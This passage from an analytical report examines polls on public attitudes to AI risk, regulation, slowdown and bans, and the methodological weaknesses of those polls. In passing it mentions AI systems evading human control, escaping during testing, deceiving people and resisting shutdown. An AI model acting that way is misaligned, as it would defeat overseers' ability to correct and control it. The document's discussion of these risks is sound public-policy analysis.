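The experiments assigned participants at random, so unlike comparisons between countries, they show that warnings can increase fear of catastrophe, at least for a short time. Advocates may therefore have caused some of the concern they cite as public support, although people persuaded by a warning do hold the view. But the headlines didn't make participants more worried about catastrophe than about present harms, which is the ranking advocates need.

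Reading a few headlines is very different from following the news for three years. More importantly, participants could express as much concern as they liked about every risk, but newspapers have limited front-page space and legislatures have limited sitting days. Extinction could therefore displace discrimination from news coverage and legislative debate even if no reader became less worried about discrimination. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, accepts that the experiments are evidence against individuals being distracted, but leaves open whether institutions are. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas make documented social, political, economic and environmental harms harder to see.

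Orembo's complaint about safety institutes is a version of this argument, since money the institutes spend on one kind of risk isn't available for another. To test it, researchers would have to compare how much grant money, staff and parliamentary hearing time went to each kind of risk before and after the extinction warnings of 2023. If spending on present harms grew more slowly where officials took up the warnings, the critics would have a strong case, whatever the public was worried about.

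## Support for regulation, slowdown and prohibition

Most people polled want some rules for AI, even if they rank it low among their country's problems. Polls on slowing or banning AI cover far fewer countries.

### Regulation

The widest evidence comes from a University of Melbourne and KPMG study of 47 countries, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025). The study found that 70% of people believe AI needs regulation, including majorities in almost every country. Only 43% think their country's existing AI laws are sufficient.

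Since 70% of people said AI needs regulation and 43% said it already has enough, at least 13% must hold both views. The 70% figure therefore overstates the demand for new laws. People in emerging economies were more likely than those in rich countries to call existing safeguards adequate, so a majority for regulation in Nigeria may include more people who are satisfied with those safeguards than a majority in Germany does.

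An even larger share, 87%, want laws against AI-generated misinformation. At least 17% must want such laws without saying that AI needs regulation, so people evidently support a specific rule more readily than "regulation" in general. Laws against misinformation address an existing harm and would do nothing to stop a company from losing control of a powerful system.

Gillespie and colleagues also asked who should regulate AI. Clear majorities in every country supported international law, and majorities in almost every country supported all the other options too, including self-regulation by industry. Such broad approval makes it hard to tell which options people would give up to get the others.

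*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a conjoint experiment, in which researchers randomly vary several features of a proposal and use people's choices to estimate how much each feature matters. The panel company Dynata surveyed 14,239 adults online in seven countries in December 2025. Each respondent chose between two imaginary regulations nine times, three times each for AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. Each regulation aimed either to protect people's safety against AI harms or to strengthen innovation, was written by either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally.

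Respondents chose the safety proposals about 56% of the time and the innovation proposals about 44%, a gap of 12 percentage points. The gaps on the other two features were about a quarter as large.

The 12-point gap understates the preference for safety. When the choice was between safety and innovation, about six in ten chose safety. In about 43% of the pairs both proposals had the same aim, so a safety proposal in those pairs was competing with another safety proposal and could win only half the time. If *p* is the share who chose safety when the alternative was innovation, then 0.43 × 0.50 + 0.57 × *p* = 0.56, which makes *p* about 0.61.

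| Country | Agreement that AI requires regulation (1–7) | Preference for safety over innovation | Preferred authors | Preferred level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.59 | Not statistically significant | Governments | National |
| United Kingdom | 5.54 | Strong | Governments | International |
| United States | 5.40 | Strong | Governments | No clear preference |
| Germany | 5.30 | Strong | Governments | International |
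| Brazil | 5.28 | Somewhat weaker | Technology firms, slightly | International |
| South Africa | 5.07 | Somewhat weaker | No clear preference | International |
| India | 4.77 | Modest | No clear preference | International |

Lundgren and Tallberg describe support for regulation as strong in all seven countries. "Moderate" might be a better word, since 4 is the neutral midpoint and the Indian average is less than one point above it. Chinese answers clustered tightly around an average of 5.59, while Indian answers were twice as spread out, so a fair number of Indian respondents must have been neutral or opposed.

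The Indian preference for safety is less certain than the table suggests. Like the Chinese preference, it falls just short of statistical significance, according to the researchers' supplement. Only 5% of the Indian sample had little education, so Dynata had to count some of those respondents as more than 17 people each. By a standard approximation, the weighted sample of 2,060 is about as informative as an unweighted sample of 300. Both preferences became significant without the weights, but the Indian result then describes an unusually well-educated group.

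People with high incomes, university-level education and professional jobs favoured safety less strongly than everyone else. This may be the most useful result for advocates, because a minister who mostly meets such people could easily underestimate how much the public cares about safety. Left-right ideology made no difference to support for safety. But "safety" here meant protection from a bad employer's software, a biased police system or an autonomous weapon, and nobody mentioned extinction.

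A 2026 YouGov paper by English, Posthofen and colleagues reports the company's 2025 surveys, in which it asked people in a range of Western countries whether it was more important for governments to regulate effectively, "even if this slows down the development of AI", or for companies to develop new technology freely. Majorities in every country chose regulation, by 78% to 8% in Britain, 76% to 10% in Australia and 71% to 14% in the United States. The margin was narrowest in Germany (59% to 19%) and Romania (55% to 20%).

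Spaniards chose regulation by 73% to 16%, although they were the most positive about AI of all the publics in the paper. People can clearly want rules for a technology without disliking it or fearing that it will kill them. In YouGov's nine-country survey, an average of 13% named robots or AI among the most likely causes of human extinction, one point fewer than named bees dying out. Advocates can fairly say that Western publics also want regulation, though not necessarily for the advocates' reasons.

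### Slowdown

In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

Several pollsters have found that a majority think AI is advancing too fast. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found 63% in February, and YouGov (2026) found 71% in early May. In Pew's survey, 16% weren't sure, whereas almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll chose one of its three answers. If Pew's undecided respondents had leaned the same way as the rest, pushing them to answer would have raised "too fast" to about 75%. AP-NORC got 64%, and more of its respondents than Pew's called the pace right or too slow. Opinion may have changed between February and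 October, but it's at least as likely that people without a firm view don't think AI is advancing too fast.

Agreement between the parties looks less secure. In a poll that YouGov finished on 1 June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. By October, Fortune reports, about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans said so. By then, heads of AI companies had called for a slowdown, and President Trump had opposed one because he said it would give China an advantage. Republicans may have followed him. Different pollsters ran the two polls, so part of the change could come from their methods, but advocates who rely on a bipartisan majority have reason to check whether it still exists.

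People who say AI is developing too fast do not necessarily want the government to slow it down. They may want a law, or they may just want time for schools and employers to adjust.

The same poll asked how important various goals should be to the American government. About eight in ten adults said keeping AI under human control was extremely or very important, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Only about half said so of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. Respondents could have called every goal important, so that 30-point difference is better evidence for the advocates than the eight in ten alone.

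What people mean by control is less clear. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the reporters that his main worry was losing his job, and described self-driving trucks on the motorway day and night. He then mentioned the film *Terminator*, in which robots kill everybody. Either fear would lead a person to want humans in charge, and a pollster would record both as the same answer.

A Fox News poll from December 2025 comes closer to posing a real trade-off. Eight in ten voters preferred careful development that manages the risks, while two in ten preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. Competition with China is the usual argument against slowing down, so it matters that so few chose speed even when the question mentioned it. "Careful" is an appealing word, though, and respondents may not have taken it to mean slow, since a company could claim to develop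 AI both carefully and fast.

In a Future of Life Institute poll of Americans in autumn 2025, 64% supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe, and 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development. The questions were separate, and at least 37% of respondents must have supported both. These are different policies, but someone could want a pause now and slow development later.

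Bryson Gillette ran that poll, and its full report, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), shows that 52% of respondents who work on AI supported unrestricted development. Heavily regulated development was the most popular approach in the same group, so some of them must have supported both. Some of the general public probably also said yes to opposite policies, in which case the 64% for a pause will include people who would have said yes to most things.

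Pollsters seem to have rarely asked people outside rich countries whether AI should slow down. The main exceptions are the Chinese polls on a pause, in which about a third of respondents were in favour. For other countries, the closest evidence is the choice between safety and innovation in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, in which Brazilians and South Africans leaned towards safety less strongly than Britons, Germans and Americans did. Even that is only a rough guide to views on a slowdown, because a rule can protect people's safety, for example by stopping employers from sacking them by algorithm, without delaying new models.

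Pollsters could just as usefully ask people in Lagos or Jakarta YouGov's question, which states that regulation may slow AI down. People there have more to lose from delay if they expect AI to provide medical care and teaching. Or they might care less about delay, since it would mostly hurt foreign companies. Advocates who now say that the world wants AI to slow down are relying on surveys of Americans and a few other Western publics.

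### Prohibition

Two American polls seem to conflict on banning advanced AI. In the Future of Life Institute's poll of 2,000 adults, 64% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI, either ever or until it is proven safe and controllable. Only 5% wanted companies to develop it as quickly as possible. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between policies, and 66% chose mandatory safety standards while 21% chose a ban.

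The 64% combines two groups who want different things. According to Bryson Gillette, 30% of adults said "never", which leaves about 34% who said "not until it is safe".

The institute describes the 5% as support for the status quo of fast, unregulated development, but respondents could also say that companies should develop the technology through normal business processes. Bryson Gillette counts both groups as "bought in" to development under current conditions. For superhuman AI, they make up 16% of adults, which is still a small minority but three times the share that the institute quotes. Max Tegmark's claim that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence presumably counts everyone outside the 5%. If so, it includes roughly 11% who favored development through normal business processes and another 16% whom the pollsters classed as ambiguous.

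The AI Policy Institute asked voters to compare three policies, two at a time. The first was mandatory standards meant to stop AI from creating bioweapons or evading human control. The second was no regulation, with users responsible for illegal activity. The third was a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. Voters preferred standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%.

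Much of the apparent conflict disappears once the various questions about stopping AI stand next to one another.

| Poll | What would stop | For how long | Alternative on offer | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Superhuman AI | For ever | Other views on how to develop it | 30% |
| Future of Life Institute | Superhuman AI | Until proven safe and controllable | Other views on how to develop it | About 34% |
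| Future of Life Institute | Advanced AI | Until proven safe | None | 64% |
| AI Policy Institute | AI smarter than humans | Until companies can show control | None | 82% |
| AI Policy Institute | Anything more powerful than today's AI | Until research proves it safe | No regulation | 63% |
| AI Policy Institute | Anything more powerful than today's AI | Until research proves it safe | Mandatory standards | 21% |

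One difference between the questions is what people would have to give up. A ban on everything more powerful than today's AI would block the next version of an ordinary chatbot, while a ban on superhuman AI would not. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 82% of voters wanted no smarter-than-human AI until companies can control it, and 66% preferred standards to the wider ban. These answers are consistent, and at least 48% of voters must have given both.

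Support for a ban depends just as much on the alternative offered. It fell from 63% when the alternative was no regulation to 21% when it was mandatory standards. At least 42% of voters, two-thirds of those who had backed the ban, must therefore have preferred standards to a ban and a ban to no regulation. A campaigner could cite these voters as either supporters or opponents of a ban, depending on which pair of options the pollster gave them.

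The same poll found a similar but smaller effect for data centres. When the alternative to a ban was a local data centre with no rules for its AI, 57% of voters supported the ban, but only 38% did when the alternative came with guardrails.

The poll also described standards that would prevent AI from evading human control. If such standards were possible, there would be little need for a ban. Supporters of prohibition think nobody knows how to write them yet, but the question gave voters no reason to suspect this. A fairer poll might tell half the sample that experts disagree about whether standards would work. If support for the ban stayed near 21% in that group, its advocates' claim to speak for the public would be seriously weakened. If support doubled, they could say that voters had chosen standards only because they believed the standards would work.

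As it stands, the 66% to 21% result helps advocates who want safety tests, licences and liability. It counts against PauseAI, which demands something close to a temporary halt to more powerful systems. ControlAI wants both licences and a ban on AI smarter than humans, so it can cite both polls, although neither shows that people would accept both measures together.

The Future of Life Institute's 64% fits the institute's own Statement on Superintelligence quite well, since the statement's prohibition is also conditional. People who never want superhuman AI and people who want it only when it is safe could both sign. They would disagree about the plan Senator Bernie Sanders announced in September 2026, which would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Support for the permanent ban is 30%, or higher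 if some of the people who said "not until it is safe" believe it never will be.

"Until it is proven safe" is the vaguest phrase in these questions. The 34% want strict regulation if proof means passing tests set by a regulator, but something close to a permanent ban if it means certainty. The same poll found that about as many people wanted AI regulated like pharmaceuticals, with extensive testing before deployment, as wanted slow, heavily regulated development. Drug laws forbid a company from selling a drug until it has shown that the drug is safe, but they let the company make the drug to test it, whereas the Statement on Superintelligence would forbid making superintelligence. This difference is crucial for a system that might escape during testing, and nobody has asked the public about it.

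The institute also says that Americans who know more about AI demand tighter safeguards. Among those who scored high on a test of what AI can already do, 79% called possible extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of low scorers. However, the correct answers included AI's ability to deceive people and to resist being shut down. Safety advocates publicise these facts, so a high score may partly reflect exposure to their arguments. Whether informed Americans side with the advocates also depends on how knowledge is measured. Among people who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert, 46% supported unrestricted development, well above most other groups.

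Both polls covered only the United States. No survey in Africa, Latin America or most of Asia seems to have let people choose between regulating superintelligence and forbidding it.

### Whom people trust to act

Many people who want AI under control don't trust the body that would carry out these remedies. Pew Research Center (2025) found that a median of 55% of adults in 25 countries trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. The figure was 89% in India and 74% in Indonesia, but 22% in Greece. In the United States, 44% trusted their own country and 47% did not.

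People generally trusted other countries' governments less. Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025) found that a median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI and 34% did not. The medians were 37% and 48% for the United States, and 27% and 60% for China.

These medians hide big regional differences. Majorities of Kenyans and Nigerians trusted both the European Union and the United States, and more of them trusted China than distrusted it. In Mexico, Argentina and Brazil, about a third or fewer trusted the European Union. Just 7% of Japanese adults trusted China, while Indonesians were more likely to trust it than not. Non-Western publics differ on who should regulate AI, as they do on how worrying it is.

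In Pew's 2026 survey, people in Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan and Sri Lanka, as well as Palestinians in the West Bank and East Jerusalem, trusted China more than the Western powers to regulate AI responsibly, according to The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026). These results show that global rules drawn up in Washington and Brussels would start with little goodwill in part of Asia. They aren't evidence that China has become more popular, because none of these populations was in the 2025 survey.

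Most of the evidence for slowdown and prohibition comes from Americans, who disagree about who should impose either. In the Fox News poll, 28% of voters wanted the technology industry to oversee AI, 26% chose state governments, 24% chose Congress and only 11% chose the president. The University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI’s Societal Impact* describes a later study in which 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in their government's ability to regulate AI, and 59% had little or no confidence that American companies would develop it responsibly. Someone with neither kind of confidence might prefer a ban to rules that they expect officials to bungle, but might also doubt that officials could enforce a ban.

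Americans in two surveys favoured giving international bodies a role in managing AI. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a survey of 2,000 adults for the research organisation RAND. It covered six ways of managing the most powerful AI, including the US government, a private company and no oversight at all. Respondents preferred multinational partnerships and partnerships between government and business, even though they had earlier said that American dominance in AI was very important. In a Future of Life Institute survey, international scientific organisations ranked first and national agencies a very close second.

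In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, however, Americans showed no clear preference between national and international rules. The wording may explain this, since a multinational partnership sounds like something the United States would belong to and perhaps lead, while regulation "at the international level" could come from anywhere. Specific proposals draw only moderate support. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 55% of voters wanted to coordinate AI standards with allies and 26% were opposed, a much smaller majority than the one for domestic safety standards.

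Five of the seven publics in the experiment preferred international rules. The two that didn't were the Americans and the Chinese, whose governments would have to sign any agreement that limited the most advanced AI. Only 13% of Americans trust China to regulate AI effectively. This distrust is an obstacle, but it doesn't necessarily rule out an agreement. Countries that trust each other have less need of a treaty, and the United States and the Soviet Union signed arms control agreements and then checked each other's compliance. Another question about trust would be less useful to advocates than asking Americans whether they would accept limits on their own companies if inspectors could verify that China was keeping to the same limits.

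The largest recent poll on international cooperation is only indirect evidence, since it had no question about AI. For the Rockefeller Foundation's *Demanding Results* (2025), the research company Focaldata surveyed 36,405 adults in 34 countries. On the closest item, "cybersecurity and digital governance", 88% considered international cooperation important. But at least 80% said the same of all 17 issues, down to protecting cultural traditions, so the responses hardly distinguish one issue from another.

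A question about trade-offs is more informative. Across all countries, 55% agreed that their country should cooperate on global challenges even if it meant compromising on some national interests. Indians (81%), South Koreans (73%), Kenyans (72%) and Nigerians (71%) were the most willing, and the Japanese (34%) the least. Americans (61%) and Chinese respondents (68%) were also above the average, which is more encouraging for a treaty than their answers about AI regulation. But when the Rockefeller Foundation's pollsters made people choose between the two, 46% wanted their country to pursue its own interests even when others disagreed, and 44% wanted it to compromise. A treaty that held back a country's own AI companies would present its public with that choice.

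## How firm and comparable the answers are

Surveys about AI have weaknesses, but an error that pushes a result in a known direction does less harm than one that could push it either way. If a poll is known to overstate hope in Nigeria, for instance, real worry there is at least as high as the published figure. People who hold the no-mandate reading think survey answers are too unreliable to show whether advocates speak for the public, but an error of this kind doesn't by itself support that conclusion.

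### Opinions from people who have not heard of AI

About half of adults in Japan, Germany, France and the United States had heard or read a lot about AI in 2025, compared with 14% in India and 12% in Kenya. Across the 25 countries Pew Research Center surveyed, awareness was strongly correlated with GDP per person (0.81, where 1 is a perfect correlation).

Many people said how they felt about AI without having said they had ever heard of it. In Pew Research Center's *Spring 2025 Global Attitudes Survey* (2025), 53% of Kenyan adults either had heard nothing about AI or did not answer the question about awareness, but only 10% did not say how its growing use made them feel. At least 43% therefore did so without reporting any awareness of AI. The figure was at least 41% in Indonesia and 3% in Germany. These people had little information about AI beyond the interviewer's one-sentence description.

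If respondents guessed at random, each of the three possible answers would get about a third of their guesses. Guessing would therefore raise measured concern in countries where fewer than a third of people are really concerned and lower it where more are, making countries look more alike than they are. But those who guessed may have favoured "equally concerned and excited", the least committal answer.

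The effect is larger for trust. In the same survey, 89% of Indians trusted their country to regulate AI effectively, but only 46% said they had heard even a little about AI. So at least 43% expressed this trust without saying they had heard anything about AI. Their answers probably reflect confidence in the Indian government more than any view of its AI policy, and the 89% overstates support for that policy.

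It is harder to say what people would think if they knew more. In many countries, people who have heard more about AI are more excited about it. But the share of Americans who had heard a lot about AI rose from 26% in 2022 to 47% in 2025, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), and Americans became more worried over roughly the same period. Lippert reports that awareness is now growing in other countries too. That growth may not make Indians or Kenyans more hopeful.

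### How "don't know" changes a ranking

When Pew asked people how they felt about AI in 2025, 26% of Indians and 20% each of Nigerians and Turks gave no answer, compared with 3% or fewer in most rich countries. Many Thais and Filipinos were also unsure about AI and jobs in 2026. When this many people don't answer, it can change which country looks more worried.

Suppose pollsters interview 1,000 adults in each of two invented countries.

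1. In Country A, 300 people are concerned about AI, 300 are not, and 400 don't know.
2. In Country B, 400 are concerned, 580 are not, and 20 don't know.
3. As a share of all adults, 30% are concerned in A and 40% in B, so B looks more worried.
4. As a share of people with an opinion, 300 out of 600 are concerned in A, or 50%, and 400 out of 980 in B, or 41%. Now A looks more worried.

Both calculations are correct, but they support different claims. Only 30% of A's people said they were worried, so an advocate can't say that half of them are. A critic also can't say that A's people have considered AI and are calmer about it than B's, because 40% of people in A have no view.

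The table makes the same calculation for some of the countries in Pew's 2025 survey.

| Country | Heard a lot about AI | No answer about feelings | More concerned than excited, all adults | More concerned than excited, those who answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 47% | 1% | 50% | 51% |
| United Kingdom | 41% | 2% | 39% | 40% |
| Kenya | 12% | 10% | 31% | 34% |
| Germany | 51% | 1% | 29% | 29% |
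| Türkiye | 19% | 20% | 26% | 33% |
| Nigeria | 17% | 20% | 24% | 30% |
| India | 14% | 26% | 19% | 26% |

Türkiye moves from three points below Germany to about three above, though gaps of that size could be due to chance. India rises by seven points but is still among the least worried countries. Published percentages therefore make middle-income countries look somewhat calmer than rich ones, but Indians are still less worried than Americans after the correction. It raises excitement in the same proportion as worry, so it can't change which feeling is more common within a country.

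Excluding people who gave no answer assumes that they would have answered like everyone else. India's figure would be 45% if all of them were concerned and 19% if none were. The true figure may be in the upper half of that range. In India, Türkiye and Kenya, people aged 50 and over were less likely than young adults to answer Pew's question about awareness, and older people are generally more worried. If they also skipped the question about feelings, some of the people who gave no answer would have said they were worried.

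People in rich countries may also be less decided than surveys suggest. When Pew asked whether people trusted the European Union to regulate AI, it offered "not sure" as an answer, and 37% of Japanese adults chose it. Pew did not offer that answer when it asked how they felt about AI, and only 1% gave no answer. Many people evidently pick a side when "not sure" isn't an option.

### Converse's argument and the reply to it

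The political scientist Philip Converse made the best-known case that people answer questions on which they have no opinion. *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964) draws on interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many of them switched sides between interviews on whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business.

Respondents' answers matched about equally well whether they were given two or four years apart. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the answers given four years apart should have matched less well. Converse concluded that a minority had fixed views and that the rest answered as though they were tossing a coin each time. This account fitted the question about power and housing better than the others in the survey. Superintelligence is at least as remote from most people's daily lives as the issue in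 that question.

The usual reply is that random answers cancel out. Imagine 1,000 people, of whom 300 are firmly worried about AI, 100 are firmly unworried, and 600 answer by tossing a coin. About 300 of the coin-tossers will say they are worried, so the poll will show about 60% worried. If the poll is repeated a year later, about half of the coin-tossers will switch answers, but the result will again be about 60%. Among the 400 people with real opinions, 75% are worried, so the random answers make the poll understate the majority.

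Random answering can make rare answers look more common than they are. If 50 people in 1,000 choose at random from five possible causes of extinction, each cause gains about one percentage point. That point would be a small part of the 42% of Americans who picked nuclear war in 2023, but it could be a quarter of the 4% who picked AI.

Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro developed the reply in *The Rational Public* (1992), using half a century of American polls. They found that collective opinion on policy was usually stable and that most changes were understandable responses to events.

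A stable average is meaningful only if it also differs from what guessing would produce. If all 1,000 people answered a two-option question by tossing coins, about 50% would pick each option every year. Americans' answers about AI differ from what guessing would produce. Pew Research Center (2026) reports that 50% of Americans were more concerned than excited in June 2025 and 52% in June 2026, while the share who were more excited went from 10% to 9%. Guessing would have given each of the three answers about a third. The order of the answers can't explain the result either, because Pew varies whether "more excited" or "more concerned" comes first.

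Averaging removes only errors that point in different directions. If a question's wording pushes every undecided person the same way, interviewing more people makes the result more precise but not more accurate. Zaller and Feldman's theory is more troubling for pollsters than Converse's because it implies that the questionnaire itself affects which ideas come to mind. This is probably a small problem for Pew's question about feelings, but it is a large one for questions about banning AI, where support depends heavily on the alternative offered.

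Some political scientists attribute unstable survey answers more to the questions than to the respondents. Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder showed in 2008 that individual Americans' views look much steadier when researchers combine answers to several questions on the same issue. Most polls on extinction from AI rely on one or two questions. Dreksler, Law and colleagues observe in *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (2025) that broad surveys about AI largely lack established, tested measures of the attitudes they ask about.

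Pollsters could repeat Converse's test for AI. Pew interviews Americans from a standing panel, so it could ask the same people about extinction from AI every year and count how many switch sides. If most did so for no obvious reason, advocates would have to stop citing the overall result as a considered view.

### Who answers online surveys

Most of what is known about public opinion on AI comes from online studies. In the database of studies from 2014 to 2023 that Dreksler and colleagues used, 91% of the public opinion studies with the relevant information were conducted online. Only 18% used probability samples, and 43% recruited people online without quotas or adjustments to make the sample resemble the population.

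Two surveys of India show how much the way people are surveyed can matter. Ipsos (2025) surveyed people online in 21 countries for Google in autumn 2024, and 33% of Indians said they knew a lot about AI, compared with 4% of Americans. Pew interviewed Indians face to face a few months later and found that 14% had heard a lot about AI, compared with 47% of Americans.

The difference in wording doesn't explain the reversal. Fewer people should say they know a lot about AI than say they have heard a lot about it. That was true by a wide margin in the United States, but in India the share who said they knew a lot was more than double the share who said they had heard a lot. Some Indians may have been more willing than Americans to call themselves knowledgeable, but Ipsos must also have reached a much more connected part of India than Pew did. In the Ipsos survey, 69% of Indians said they had used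 an AI application such as ChatGPT in the past year, while 35% of those in Pew's survey had heard nothing at all about AI. These groups shouldn't overlap, but they add up to 104%, even without the 19% who gave Pew no answer.

In many countries, people who are online almost constantly are more likely than others to be mainly excited about AI. Online surveys therefore probably overstate excitement in India and Nigeria and understate general worry. Correcting this would narrow the gap between those countries and the West, which would strengthen advocates' claim to speak for the public.

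Estimates of the fear of extinction may be biased in the opposite direction. If frequent AI users in India fear extinction more than other people do, as frequent users do in the United States, an online poll there would overstate the fear that matters most to advocates.

### Agreeing out of habit, and agreeing in translation

Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with survey statements regardless of their content, can make a public look more worried, more hopeful and keener on regulation at the same time. A simple precaution is to compare agreement with statements that point in opposite directions. If acquiescence raises both figures by the same amount, subtracting one from the other removes the effect.

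In Jungherr and colleagues' study of nine countries, British agreement that unchecked AI could pose existential threats was 0.71 points higher than Chinese agreement on a seven-point scale. Britons rated that statement 1.36 points above the statement that AI will help humanity with such threats, whereas Chinese respondents rated it 0.25 points below. Measured by the difference between the two ratings, the countries are 1.61 points apart, so a habit of agreeing with statements may have made Chinese respondents look more like Britons than they are. However, this difference measures the balance between fear and hope, and a person can feel both strongly.

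High agreement does not always come from a habit of agreeing. In Pew's 2025 survey, 79% of Nigerians trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, 79% trusted China and 72% trusted the European Union, but only 46% trusted Nigeria. People who were agreeing out of habit would be unlikely to rate their own country so much lower.

Translation can bias results in either direction. UNDP's *2025 Global Survey on AI and Human Development* (2025) covered 21 countries in 36 languages. "Nervous" in English can describe slight unease or serious anxiety, and a translator may have to choose between them. Fewer people will agree with a stronger word. "Existential", which caused trouble in Jungherr and colleagues' study, is worse because some people may not know the word.

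People in different countries may use the same scale differently, even when the translation is perfect. In a study published in 2004, the political scientist Gary King and colleagues asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in government. Chinese respondents reported more say than Mexicans, who had recently voted out a party that had ruled for seven decades. The researchers also asked everyone to rate the same imaginary citizens, some with more influence than others. When they compared people's self-ratings with their ratings of these citizens, Mexicans ranked higher than Chinese respondents.

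AI pollsters could use this method, for example by describing a father who sometimes lies awake wondering whether AI will leave his children without work, and asking people in each country how nervous he is. Until someone does this, a trend within one country is more reliable evidence than a gap of a few points between two. The wording of the questions and people's habits in answering them stay roughly the same from year to year, even if nobody knows how they compare between countries.

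### Who pays for the polls

Sponsors can affect results through question wording and the choice of which answers to publish. In medicine, industry funding is associated with conclusions that favour industry, and Dreksler and colleagues warn that those who pay for opinion research may likewise "cherry-pick" results or leave inconvenient ones unpublished. Polls on AI by the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and the AI Policy Institute are more likely to overstate support for limits, while those paid for by companies that sell AI are more likely to overstate enthusiasm. Ipsos (2026) did another survey for Google in autumn 2025, of roughly 21,000 adults in 21 countries.

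A sponsor's interest is not always obvious from its name. Zhang and Johnson note that, despite the similar names, the polling firm Public First is not affiliated with Public First Action, a political group that Anthropic backs.

Results that a sponsor had reason to dislike deserve more trust, such as the negative American result in Gallup's survey with Microsoft and AI's last place in the Seismic Foundation's list of today's problems. Unpublished polls are a bigger problem, because outsiders can't tell how many there are. They probably distort the evidence on remedies most, because a campaigner can try several wordings and publish the one that gets the most support.

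### What happens when people hear the arguments

Advocates may reply that it matters little if opinions aren't firm, because people who learned more would come to agree. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares 2026) reports a small test of this. On 11 March 2026, about 180 people attended a public talk at Harvard University on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book and is president of MIRI, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, both raising counterarguments and drawing out his case, and the audience asked questions at the end.

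The audience answered the same anonymous questions before and after. One asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, if companies kept developing it largely unimpeded. The researchers could match the before and after answers of 89 people.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median probability | 40–60% | 60–80% |
| Average probability | 50.5% | 56.9% |
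| Agree that reducing extinction risk should be a global priority | 93% | 96% |
| Strongly agree | 73% | 85% |

The median makes the change look larger than it was. People chose from seven bands, some of them 20 points wide, so a modest shift moved the median into the next band. The average rose by only about six points. Of the 89 people, 54 did not change their answer, 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

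Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to follow up the counterarguments, but two people are too few to support any conclusion.

Nearly every weakness of the study exaggerates agreement with the advocates. People chose to attend a talk with an alarming title, and before it began, they already thought catastrophe was about as likely as not. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%, though they weren't asked to assume that companies would be left alone. Forty people answered only the first survey, and if some of them had lost interest or patience, the results from those who answered both make the talk look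 more persuasive than it was. Soares helped to write the study. No comparison group heard a critic speak for the same length of time, and nobody checked whether the change lasted a week.

The "global priority" figures are more useful for showing how sampling affects the answers. The question used the exact words of the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, as other pollsters had. In July 2023, 70% of American voters agreed in a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute. In 2024, about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates did. Kestin and Soares say their higher figure is consistent with rising concern as AI has improved. But the students were surveyed a year after the voters and were far less likely to agree, so differences between the groups probably matter more than the date.

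The Harvard study and Hoes and Gilardi's experiments make it plausible that people who hear the case for extinction risk become more worried, at least in the short term. They don't show that an informed public would side with advocates. Testing that would require randomly chosen people to hear both sides at length, as in Stanford's deliberation on AI policy, but with superintelligence as the subject.

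### The Global Dialogues

The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public input into AI, runs the most ambitious repeated exercise across countries. In 2025 it held seven rounds of its Global Dialogues with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. Participants answered through software that uses AI to draw out their reasons as well as their opinions.

In the Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI*, 55% of respondents expected AI to make good jobs less available and 28% expected it to make them more available. But 53% expected AI to improve the well-being of their communities, and 23% expected AI to worsen it. More respondents trusted chatbots (55%) than AI companies (about 34%).

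The project describes its participants as a representative sample of the globe, but 67% of them used AI for emotional support at least once a month. That figure is hard to believe for the whole world, since a few months earlier more than half of Indians and Kenyans did not say they had heard of AI. The sample must include far too many AI users, so participants' hope about communities is probably higher than the public's. Their pessimism about jobs is more convincing, because a majority expected losses even in a group so favourable to AI.

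The project also has ties to OpenAI, which introduced it at an event in its forum as a past collaborator on the company's Democratic Inputs to AI initiative. That doesn't show that OpenAI paid for the Dialogues, and the finding of low trust in AI companies is unfavorable to OpenAI.

The Dialogues give advocates only modest help on remedies. The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports that nearly half of participants wanted stricter rules for AI than for ordinary apps, and that most held builders chiefly responsible for what AI agents do. Support for strict rules is lower than in many American polls, perhaps because participants like AI more or because the question was about software that books flights and answers emails.

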